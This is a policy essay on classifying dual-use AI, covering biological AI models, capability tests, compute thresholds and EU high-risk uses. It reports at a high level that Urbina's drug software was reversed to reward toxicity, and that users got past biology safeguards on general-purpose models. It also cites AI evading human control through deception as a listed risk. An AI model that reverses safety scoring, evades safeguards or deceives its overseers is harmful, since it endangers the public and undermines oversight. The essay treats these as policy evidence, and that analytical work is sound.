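*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) defines a biological AI model as one trained on a substantial amount of biological data other than ordinary language. The data may be DNA or protein sequences, the shapes of molecules, measurements of what molecules do, or images. Some of these models learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text.

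AI models built for biology and chemistry mostly produce predictions and designs. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey of automated research, reports that the model's public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. EVEScape predicts which mutations would help a virus escape the human immune response, which could help vaccine makers prepare for them. Other models design proteins that do not exist in nature, including possible medicines.

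Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) use a slightly wider definition in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, adding any model "capable of meaningfully manipulating" a lot of biological data. A general language model that learned mostly from text but can edit a DNA sequence on request would probably fall outside Hanke and colleagues' definition but might meet the wider one.

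Neither definition clearly covers software that learns only from chemical data, although the best-known demonstration of misuse came from chemistry. That demonstration, which Fabio Urbina and colleagues published in 2022, is the experiment with 40,000 molecules that opened Evans's essay on dual use. Their drug-discovery software normally penalised predicted toxicity, and they reversed the scoring to reward it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such software. Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the experiment did not show that they were poisonous. It also did not show how hard it would be to produce one or use it against people.

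The demonstration makes the category difficult to define by purpose. Drug companies have to predict toxicity to keep their medicines safe, and Urbina and colleagues used this ordinary and useful part of their software to look for toxic molecules instead. Reviewers would need to consider what a model can do as well as what its developers intend it to do.

At least there are few enough of these models to make that realistic. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. They also report that most biological models so far pose no substantial risk. If reviewers wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, as in the earlier illustration, a pool of 1,100 would produce about 11 false alarms, compared with about 1,000 from a pool of 100,000 AI projects. Reviewers would probably also make mistakes less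 often, because the models all belong to related fields.

### Judging capabilities instead of pathogens

Pannu and colleagues want developers to test biological models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. They advise against organising the tests around named pathogens, for much the same reasons that led officials to drop the list of biological agents. Biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and a model might design something that has no name to list. A list can also make people feel safer than they are. They would still use lists to decide who may possess an organism, because those organisms already exist.

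They would begin with capabilities that could help someone create a disease able to cause a pandemic-scale outbreak in people, animals or plants. A transmissible virus can reach people who were nowhere near its release, whereas a toxin can kill many people but harms only those exposed to it. They acknowledge that this priority departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on small, common accidents. They chose it because testing every model for every possible harm would take too much effort. The choice resembles officials' decision to limit the old list to 15 agents and toxins, and it has a similar drawback. Testing software like Urbina's would have to wait, because nerve agents do not spread from person to person.

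To specify what the tests should look for, Pannu and colleagues matched each outcome in the 2024 US policy to things that AI might do. The main pairs are as follows.

| Outcome in the 2024 policy | Matching AI capability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen spreads more easily | Designing or simulating changes that would make it more transmissible |
| A pathogen becomes more harmful | Designing changes that would increase its virulence, or make a harmless microbe dangerous |
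| A toxin becomes stronger, or someone creates a new one | Designing toxic molecules or proteins |
| A pathogen infects new hosts | Designing changes that would let an animal pathogen infect people |
| A pathogen escapes detection | Designing genetic sequences that standard checks would not recognise |
| A pathogen resists immunity or treatment | Designing pathogens that existing vaccines or drugs would not stop |
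| Someone re-creates an extinct or enhanced pandemic pathogen | Guiding a person through the laboratory work, or automating it |

Pannu and colleagues' categories are much narrower than the ones Grinbaum and Adomaitis derived from the same tradition. For example, they keep the biological meaning of "range of hosts", so they don't cover a cheaper way to train chatbots. Two biologists could probably agree on whether a proposed model was meant to do something in one of these categories.

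It is harder to agree on whether a model has these capabilities. When Pannu and colleagues published the table in May 2025, they considered only one of them, generating virus variants that evade immunity, to be fully realised and scientifically confirmed. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, asked virologists what would convince them that a model could design a new pathogen, and everyone who answered wanted at least some laboratory evidence. But to produce that evidence, someone would have to make the suspected pathogen, which oversight is meant to prevent. Officials have asked for "peaceful proxy" tests, which measure a similar but harmless ability. A proxy is only useful if success at it predicts success at the dangerous task, and this is difficult to check without attempting the dangerous task.

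Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing some models before anyone trains them. Reviewers would judge the developers' plans, which avoids the need for a dangerous test. Developers usually build a biological model for a particular job. EVEScape's developers, for example, set out to predict how viruses escape immunity, so a reviewer could have recognised that capability in a proposal. Language models, by contrast, often acquire skills that nobody planned. If a proposal triggered a review, reviewers would weigh the model's risks against its benefits and recommend precautions. In extreme cases, they could advise against building it.

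The reviewers would also consider whether the model was likely to do more than freely available models. Stanford's panel wanted to know something similar about the satellite project, and considering it here would keep reviewers from spending months on a tool that adds nothing to what a misuser already has.

This approach works less well for biological foundation models, which learn from a broad range of data and can later be adapted by others to many tasks. Hanke and colleagues concede that these models' dangerous capabilities are less apparent in advance, and that even experts may disagree about what they can "reasonably" anticipate. They suggest having at least two independent reviewers per case and keeping an anonymous register of past decisions. Over time, the register would show how often reviewers disagree, a figure nobody has for most of the categories in biology.

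### Sorting models by their training data

The argument from breadth would fail if dangerous projects shared some feature that an official could see without knowing the projects' uses. Training data is the best candidate, because developers have to choose it before training begins and a reviewer can check their choice without predicting what the finished model will do.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, by how much the data would be expected to add to a model's dangerous capabilities. Higher levels would have stricter technical controls. Hanke and colleagues propose reviewing any model whose developers plan to use data from level 1 or above. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The proposal's supporters want most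 biological data to remain open, with controls on only a narrow band.

In this field, a model's training data is a reasonable guide to its capabilities. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological AI tools to continue learning from patterns in large datasets. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on that report, explains that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. This scarcity makes oversight easier, because developers can't easily replace measurements that only a few laboratories have made. There is also some evidence that withholding data works as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left some viral sequences out of its training data, and Hanke and colleagues report that this weakened its performance on tasks open to misuse while preserving its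 general usefulness.

However, if developers publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone who has the excluded sequences can train the model further on them. Many of these sequences are already public, and no one can recall them. The data-level proposal therefore focuses on governing newly created data, which leaves out a large stock of older data.

Restrictions can also obstruct the people who defend against disease. The National Academies warn that removing data on harmful organisms may make a model worse at designing vaccines. They also report that vaccine researchers who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 to work on mpox had to wait several weeks for access, because its developers had planned to block certain viral sequences. That case involved the use of a finished model, but restricting training data would raise the same difficulty. Vaccine designers need much of the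 information that a misuser would want, most urgently during an outbreak.

A data trigger is still the clearest of the proposals, because a university can check whether a dataset has a level more easily than it can predict what a model will learn. It is too early to say how much of the danger the levels would cover, because experts still have to define them in more detail. Pathogen data levels would in any case not cover the toxicity records that a drug company uses.

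### A file and an organism

All of these proposals apply to computational research, whose designs must be physically made before they can infect anyone. The National Academies expect significant bottlenecks in turning an AI-designed sequence for a possible pathogen into the pathogen itself. They expect far fewer for a single protein, such as an antibody or a toxin, because a virus is much more complex. This complicates the advice to put pandemics first, because the designs with the worst potential outcomes also require the most further work. A toxin design is closer to a usable product but threatens fewer people.

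The gap for viruses may be narrowing. Hanke and colleagues note that researchers have used genomic language models to help generate new genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. The work raised concerns that similar methods might work for small viruses with pandemic potential.

The July 2026 US policy treats designing an organism on a computer differently from making it. Suppose a university team trains a model to predict which changes would help a bird flu virus spread between people. The policy does not prohibit federal funding for the model, its predictions, or a new virus that exists only as a file. If the team then asks for money to make the virus, the policy applies just as it would if the team had thought of the changes without a computer. If the work involves an entity of concern, such as a listed foreign institution, the computational part is ineligible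 for funding too.

The clause makes clear what the government prohibits, but not what universities must review. They have to evaluate all their life-sciences research, which the US Government defines to include bioinformatics, so a cautious university might review the model anyway. It would then have to apply definitions written for research "with a biological agent", and a computer file is arguably not one. The 2024 policy was slightly more demanding because it encouraged, but did not require, institutions to review models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen. Under the new policy, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

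This line is easy to apply, because two universities will nearly always agree on whether a proposal includes making something. It also matches the stage at which a design becomes physically dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that people would have to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it has any practical use, and that it may not work.

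Many virologists would probably oppose a fixed list of forbidden computer experiments. Walsh and Gronvall analysed interviews with 20 people, 19 of them academic virologists, from May to July 2024. Almost all opposed such a list when asked whether any experiments should be off limits even on a computer. Some thought the real risk comes from laboratory work, which safety rules already cover. A few added conditions, such as limiting some experiments to a controlled environment with restricted access. The interviews took place two years before the July policy, and most of the virologists did not yet use AI routinely in their research. They also had a professional interest in avoiding more rules. Their answers are more useful as evidence of how the research works than of how dangerous the models might become.

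The main objection is that research results can spread without the organism. Officials included information hazards among the harmful consequences that can make an experiment too dangerous to fund, yet the clause exempts research whose only product is information. If the bird flu team publishes its predictions, the next person to use them may work somewhere that receives no federal money, where the policy only encourages review. The drafters acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require further legislation. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to submit a research proposal, though rules on buying synthetic DNA may catch some of these cases.

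A review that begins only when someone plans to make something would come too late to influence the model, because a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. A university, by contrast, can cancel a laboratory experiment at any point before it starts.

### General models that use specialist tools

Even a well-defined category of biological models would leave out much of the AI that could help someone misuse biology. Walsh and Gronvall point out that few AI tools produce the kind of output that pathogen reviewers normally oversee. Many more tools, such as software for redesigning useful proteins, come from projects unrelated to pathogens, and someone could in theory apply them to a pathogen.

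General-purpose models make specialist programs easier to use. Users of these programs usually have to prepare the right kind of file and understand the result themselves. A language model connected to the program can take a request in ordinary words, choose the tool, run it and explain the result. Pannu and colleagues reported early signs in 2025 that language models could help people use biological models in this way, and some companies had already added chatbot interfaces to protein-design software. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid progress in combining biological models with general reasoning models and AI agents.

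Suppose a company builds a language model without any restricted biological data, and a university builds a protein-design program for treating cancer. Neither project aims to create a capability of concern, so a review based on purpose or data might pass both. Someone else could then connect the two systems in an afternoon. Any dangerous capability would come from the combination, which no one ever proposed as a research project.

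The last row of Pannu and colleagues' table has the same problem. Guiding a person through laboratory work is mainly a job for a language model, so their list of biological capabilities extends beyond biological models. The Congressional Research Service gives a recent example of how blurred the boundary has become, citing Anthropic's September 2026 report that people had got around biology-related safeguards on its general-purpose models. They were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant any harm.

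### AI scientist systems

Some systems now combine computation with laboratory work. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that combines most stages of research: forming a hypothesis from existing knowledge, choosing and carrying out an experiment to test it, interpreting the result and revising the hypothesis. The first was Adam, a robot system that studied yeast genes. Its successor, Eve, tested possible drugs and used the results of each round to choose what to test next. King calls systems like Eve self-driving laboratories because they search efficiently within a fixed area but need not explain what they find.

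Language models have made these systems more flexible. Coscientist, for example, uses language models connected to internet search, computer code and automated equipment to plan and perform chemistry tasks. Another system, SAMPLE, has run repeated cycles of designing, making and testing proteins. King, who is enthusiastic about the field, acknowledges that no existing system has the breadth or independence of a first-rate human scientist. People still choose the subject, the materials and the actions that the equipment may perform.

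A system of this kind crosses the July policy's line every time it moves from a design to an experiment. The proposal to build it might describe a general aim, such as finding more stable enzymes, without naming experiments, because the software will choose them later. A reviewer could not then tell from the proposal whether the project would create a dangerous organism.

Reviewers could instead examine the limits on the system. If the laboratory stocks no pathogens and the software can't order new materials, reviewers can rule out many dangerous experiments without knowing which harmless ones the system will run. This is practical as long as people set those limits in advance, as they do for most current systems. It will become harder if systems choose their own questions across a broad field, which King expects at higher levels of autonomy.

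### A laboratory trial with novices

General-purpose models fall outside this category, and how much that matters depends partly on how much they help people in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants worked independently on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

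The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, possibly because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

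Some results suggested that AI helped. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though a difference of that size could be due to chance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and people with AI were more likely to reach each of them except one. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

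So few people finished that the main comparison is fragile. If two more people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The tasks were also simpler than a real project, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain their own materials or combine the separate steps into one process.

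The trial's largest limitation is the age of the models. It ended in August 2025 and mostly took place before GPT-5 came out. Participants struggled most where the models gave them incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors of that kind. They caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for current AI. The trial also tested only novices, so it provides no evidence about trained biologists who use a general model to operate specialist tools.

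## How categories go out of date as capabilities grow

Categories can go out of date, as the models in Hong and colleagues' trial did. According to premise 4, AI's capabilities change faster than anyone can revise a list. Biology's list of 15 agents and toxins lasted twelve years, and its main fault was its omissions. An AI category can be complete and accurate when officials write it and still become inaccurate within a year or two.

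### Three ways a category ages

Models sometimes gain abilities that nobody planned. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for example, is a general-purpose model that is also very good at computer security. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* attributes its security ability to broader skills, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find weak points in it. A list of dual-use research that included "AI built to attack computers" would probably miss a project whose stated aim was better programming.

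A finished model can also gain abilities if someone connects it to tools, trains it a little further, or lets it use more computing power on each answer, for example by having it attempt a problem a thousand times and keeping the best result. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that an AI agent's capability lies as much in the software around the model as in the model itself. Further training typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A reviewer who approved a model last year may therefore need to review it again, even though nobody has built a new one.

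A given ability gets cheaper to build over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model similar abilities at a much lower cost. A rule written for a few rich companies then has to cover universities and start-ups too.

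Officials can add an entry for a new ability and re-examine old models when new tools appear. But when an ability becomes cheaper to develop, they have to change how they decide which developers to watch. AI laws have mostly identified these developers with a compute threshold, a trigger based on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

### Executive Order 14110 and the European line

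President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" by five features. The model learns from broad data, generally without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and applies across a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

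The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting security holes for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The phrase "could be easily modified" also covered finished models that gain abilities through further training. The parameter count was likely to go out of date sooner, because developers keep finding ways to fit the abilities of large models into small ones.

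Most of this is hard to check before a model exists, so the order also set two computing thresholds. Until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, companies had to report any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models that learned primarily from biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies had to describe their training plans and security measures, say who owned the finished model's weights, and share the results of safety tests, but they did not need permission to continue.

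The order also required reports on computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological threshold in about 17 minutes. The lower threshold let officials learn of specialist models that a single threshold would have missed, though a model trained only on DNA would arguably not meet the order's condition of broad data.

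According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. It had lasted less than 15 months, so a political decision ended this category before its numbers were far out of date.

The European Union's compute threshold is still in force. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

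### A fixed line when training gets cheaper

Suppose that an ability takes exactly 10^26 operations to train today, and that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After t years, a developer needs

operations needed = 10^26 ÷ 3^t.

The table also shows what happens if efficiency improves six times a year.

| Years from now | Operations needed at 3 times a year | Operations needed at 6 times a year |
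|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |

At the slower rate, the computing needed falls tenfold in about two years and one month, and 81-fold in four years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would cover the first developer to reach the ability but miss an efficient one a year later. Computing power also gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Together, these trends would reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to about $430,000 in four years.

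The threefold rate is quite uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* cites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of about sixfold, but its results for three families of models ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

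*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether a single yearly rate makes sense. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: a new neural network design called the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, companies with enormous budgets gain the most from better methods, and the table may exaggerate how soon the ability becomes available to a small laboratory.

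This uncertainty also makes it hard to correct the line automatically. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) considers "effective compute" as an alternative, which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods. If methods had become three times as efficient, a run of 4 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26 and cross the US line. But if the true improvement could be anywhere between 1 and 50 times, the same run could count as anything from 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27, and companies could dispute whether it crossed the line.

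More models cross a fixed computing threshold because developers keep training larger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing used for the largest models grows about fivefold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Its central projections are probably too low, because they rely on a database that includes only notable models.

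Officials would have to lower the computing threshold to keep catching the same ability, but raise it to keep the number of reviews manageable. A fixed threshold therefore gets worse at both over time. Officials could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the computing used in the largest training run so far, so that it would rise as that run grew. But if the largest run grew fivefold a year while the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold, the threshold would rise 15-fold a year relative to the computing that ability required. Reviewers would have fewer models to examine, but developers would soon be able to build models with the same dangerous ability without review.

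### What crossing the line tells a regulator

A model that crosses the compute threshold was expensive to train and is probably among the more capable models of its time. A regulator can know this early, because developers plan their computing before training starts. Developers only have to state how large the training run will be, which is easier than forecasting the result of an experiment, as biologists had to do.

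The amount of computing used to train a model does not show what the model can do, what data it learned from, or who will use it. Of two models just above a training threshold, one might be excellent at chemistry and the other at writing songs. The measure is also less informative about models below the threshold, because more computing when a model is used can make up for less training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could raise a model below a threshold to the level of models above it. But a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual computing might not be able to use most of it well.

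Counting the computing that people use after training would create a different problem. The same model might be above the threshold for a customer who lets it work on a question for a week and below it for one who wants an answer in a second. Ansari points out that neither the US order nor the EU Act imposes any duty based on this kind of computing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is right if a threshold is meant to measure risk, but supporters of thresholds usually claim less. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes the threshold as an initial filter, and Ansari accepts it as a pre-screen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly supports governing AI through computing, predicted that progress in hardware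 and software would weaken many such measures. As a filter, the threshold does the job that the list of organisms once did for NIH, but it needs regular adjustment.

### Who can move the line

In principle, the EU could change its threshold quickly enough to refute premise 4. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary, and the Commission can do so without renegotiating the whole Act.

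In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief national governments that September about updating the threshold, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. In April 2026, tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). As of 27 July 2026, the official text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

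Changing one number takes little drafting, so the delay probably has more to do with deciding what the threshold should achieve. It would have to rise to give local firms relief, but fall to keep covering the same abilities. Companies also need some predictability, because it is hard to plan a months-long training run if the rules may change halfway through. US health officials made a faster change for H7N9 bird flu in 2013, but people were dying at the time.

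The US government now relies on tests instead. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" through classified tests of their cyber abilities. The order gave agencies 60 days to define the term. Companies can choose whether to take part.

### Measuring how quickly abilities grow

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Most of these tasks involve software. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

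METR changed its calculations in March 2026, which reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Doubling times of four and seven months are therefore reasonable for a calculation, though 89 days is shorter than either. The horizon is hard to measure at all for the newest models. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

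AI has improved similarly quickly at mathematics. When the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 extremely hard problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were also faulty and no model could solve them, a score of 5% meant solving about 9% of the sound ones. The corrections therefore explain only a small part of the rise. Epoch has since declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems can no longer distinguish between the best models.

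Even an expert survey can go out of date before publication. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts, was completed on 5 December 2024 and published in January. After OpenAI shared early results from its new o3 model in between, Bengio, who chaired the report, added a note about a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

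### Review cycles and doubling times

Under the July 2026 biology policy, the US Government must review the rules and update them "as necessary, at least every 4 years". Officials have to consider new risks from scientific and technological advances, but they could decide that no change is needed. If some measure of ability doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by

growth = 2^(T ÷ d).

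Four years contain 12 doublings if each takes four months, or about 7 if each takes seven months. The table applies the formula to that four-year cycle and to some shorter intervals from the rules for biology.

| Interval | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, the target for the national board's review of a project | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
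| 1 year, the longest gap between checks of an approved project's risk plan | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years, roughly the gap between the policies of 2024 and 2026 | 64 times | 11 times |
| 4 years, the longest gap between reviews of the policy | 4,096 times | 116 times |

Over four years, a one-hour horizon would become either 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work, or 116 hours, about three weeks. These calculations are not forecasts, and the trend could also slow down or stop.

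The length of a software task also does not measure danger, so the table compares speeds but not levels of risk. A model that becomes able to work for a month on an accounting program may know no more about viruses than before, while a fraudster's message that takes only minutes to write can do a lot of harm.

The delay in updating the definition seems to matter more than the delay in reviewing projects. A 90-day review is fast enough to judge a project before the technology has changed much. But the committee might be applying a four-year-old definition, and shortening the review to 30 days would not fix that. If officials updated the definition every year, they would face a three- to eightfold change, which is still large but much easier to anticipate than a change of hundreds or thousands of times.

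### Does biology stand still?

Biology also changes quickly, as the construction of horsepox and the July policy's new entry for mirror organisms show. No one has measured biology's progress in a way that can be fairly compared with METR's figures, so the claim that AI moves faster is based partly on impressions.

Lists of dangerous organisms and compute thresholds go out of date differently. Anthrax was dangerous in 2012 and still is, so the main problem with an old list is the organisms it leaves out. An old compute threshold also leaves things out, because it misses models that need less compute to reach the same capabilities, but it has a second problem in that it covers a growing number of models that have become ordinary. Officials can fix the list by adding organisms, whereas raising the threshold would miss more of the efficient models and lowering it would cover more of the ordinary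 ones.

Gains on tests may also have little effect on real-world harm. Bengio wrote that there was no evidence yet about o3's impact outside tests. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished the core tasks. If dangerous abilities develop much more slowly than test scores rise, premise 4 is much weaker.

This is a good objection to any calculation that treats 4,096 times the task length as 4,096 times the danger. It is weaker for computer security, because software tests measure skills close to those an attacker needs. In biology, the tested skills are further from those an attacker needs, and only slow laboratory work can show how much further. By the time the results are ready, companies have replaced the models that were studied, so officials who wait for proof of harm will always have somewhat old evidence. This delay is a reason to check categories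 often, but it does not justify assuming that the danger doubles whenever a test score does.

The best objection to premise 4 is that a broad standard goes out of date more slowly than a list or a number. The 2023 order's definition still makes sense three years later, because a model that helps amateurs build weapons is a serious risk however many operations were used to train it. Mondaq praises the AI Act for similarly not depending on a fixed list of technologies. Premise 4 is therefore much stronger against numbers and lists than against a standard based on consequences.

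Even if a standard's wording stays current, findings made under it can go out of date. Suppose reviewers find in January that a model gives amateurs no serious help with weapons. If someone connects the model to better laboratory software in June, that finding may no longer be true. The reviewers would have to learn of the change and repeat their tests. Biologists already find it hard to agree on what counts as a "substantial risk" when they judge a project once. AI reviewers would have to answer an equally vague question about the same model repeatedly.

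## Classifying uses, capabilities and materials instead of research

Officials can also regulate AI without sorting research projects. They can regulate systems once they are put to particular uses, as the European Union does with its list of high-risk uses. They can test what finished models can do, as AI companies do when they check for dangerous capabilities. They can also control the physical materials needed to carry out a harmful design, and the US government has begun to require checks on orders of synthetic DNA. These methods still need categories, but the categories apply to something that already exists, such as a product or an order, so classifying it requires less prediction.

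### High-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement, border control and employment. The entry on hiring applies to AI systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons" (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Another entry covers systems that decide on promotions and dismissals, assign tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor their performance. The annex also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive benefits and services.

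A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and the company that develops and sells it, known as the provider, is the first to judge whether it is on the list. A spam filter and a program that filters job applications might work in much the same way, but only the second is high-risk. This category is easier to apply than one based on what research might lead to, because a company that sells a hiring tool has to advertise it as one.

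Software that only assists with a decision is harder to classify. Article 6, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lets a provider treat some listed systems as not high-risk if it documents its reasons. A program that only converts CVs to a common format would probably qualify. According to the European Commission, a system that evaluates candidates and recommends them to employers does not, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also treat tools that materially influence a hiring decision as potentially high-risk, even if a human makes the final choice. That seems sensible, since a recruiter who receives 500 applications may read only the 20 that the software ranks highest.

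The provider of a high-risk system must assess and reduce its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it. For most uses in Annex III, the provider itself checks that the system complies before selling it. Regulators can investigate later and impose fines.

None of this applies yet. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, they will begin on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow establishment of national authorities.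 Legislators had agreed on the list of high-risk uses two years earlier, so choosing the uses took less time than working out what providers should do about them.

A list of uses should go out of date slowly. Employers will still be choosing between applicants in 2030, so the entry on hiring shouldn't need rewriting each time a better model appears. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Some new harms require a change to the Act itself. After image generators made it easy to create fake intimate pictures of real people, legislators used the 2026 amendment to ban systems that generate such images without consent, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The bans take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

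The annex covers harms outside the scope of the biology policies, such as a family losing its benefits because of a faulty prediction. But it applies only after someone has chosen a use. If a university team finds a way to infer people's personalities from their writing with a language model, the annex does not cover the method, even if employers will obviously want it. The annex applies when a company turns the method into a hiring tool, and by then other companies may have it too.

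Uses of general-purpose models can also be hard to detect. A manager might paste ten CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking. The Act can transfer the provider's duties to someone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, but a regulator may never hear about this use. Persuasion raises a similar problem. Annex III lists systems intended to influence how people vote, which would include a chatbot that a political party built to win over voters, but not the general models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, even though a few written instructions were enough to make those models very persuasive about politics.

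Annex III has no entry for designing weapons. This is understandable, because someone planning to poison people is unlikely to comply with requirements to keep technical records or arrange human oversight. But it means that the most serious biological and chemical dangers need another category.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

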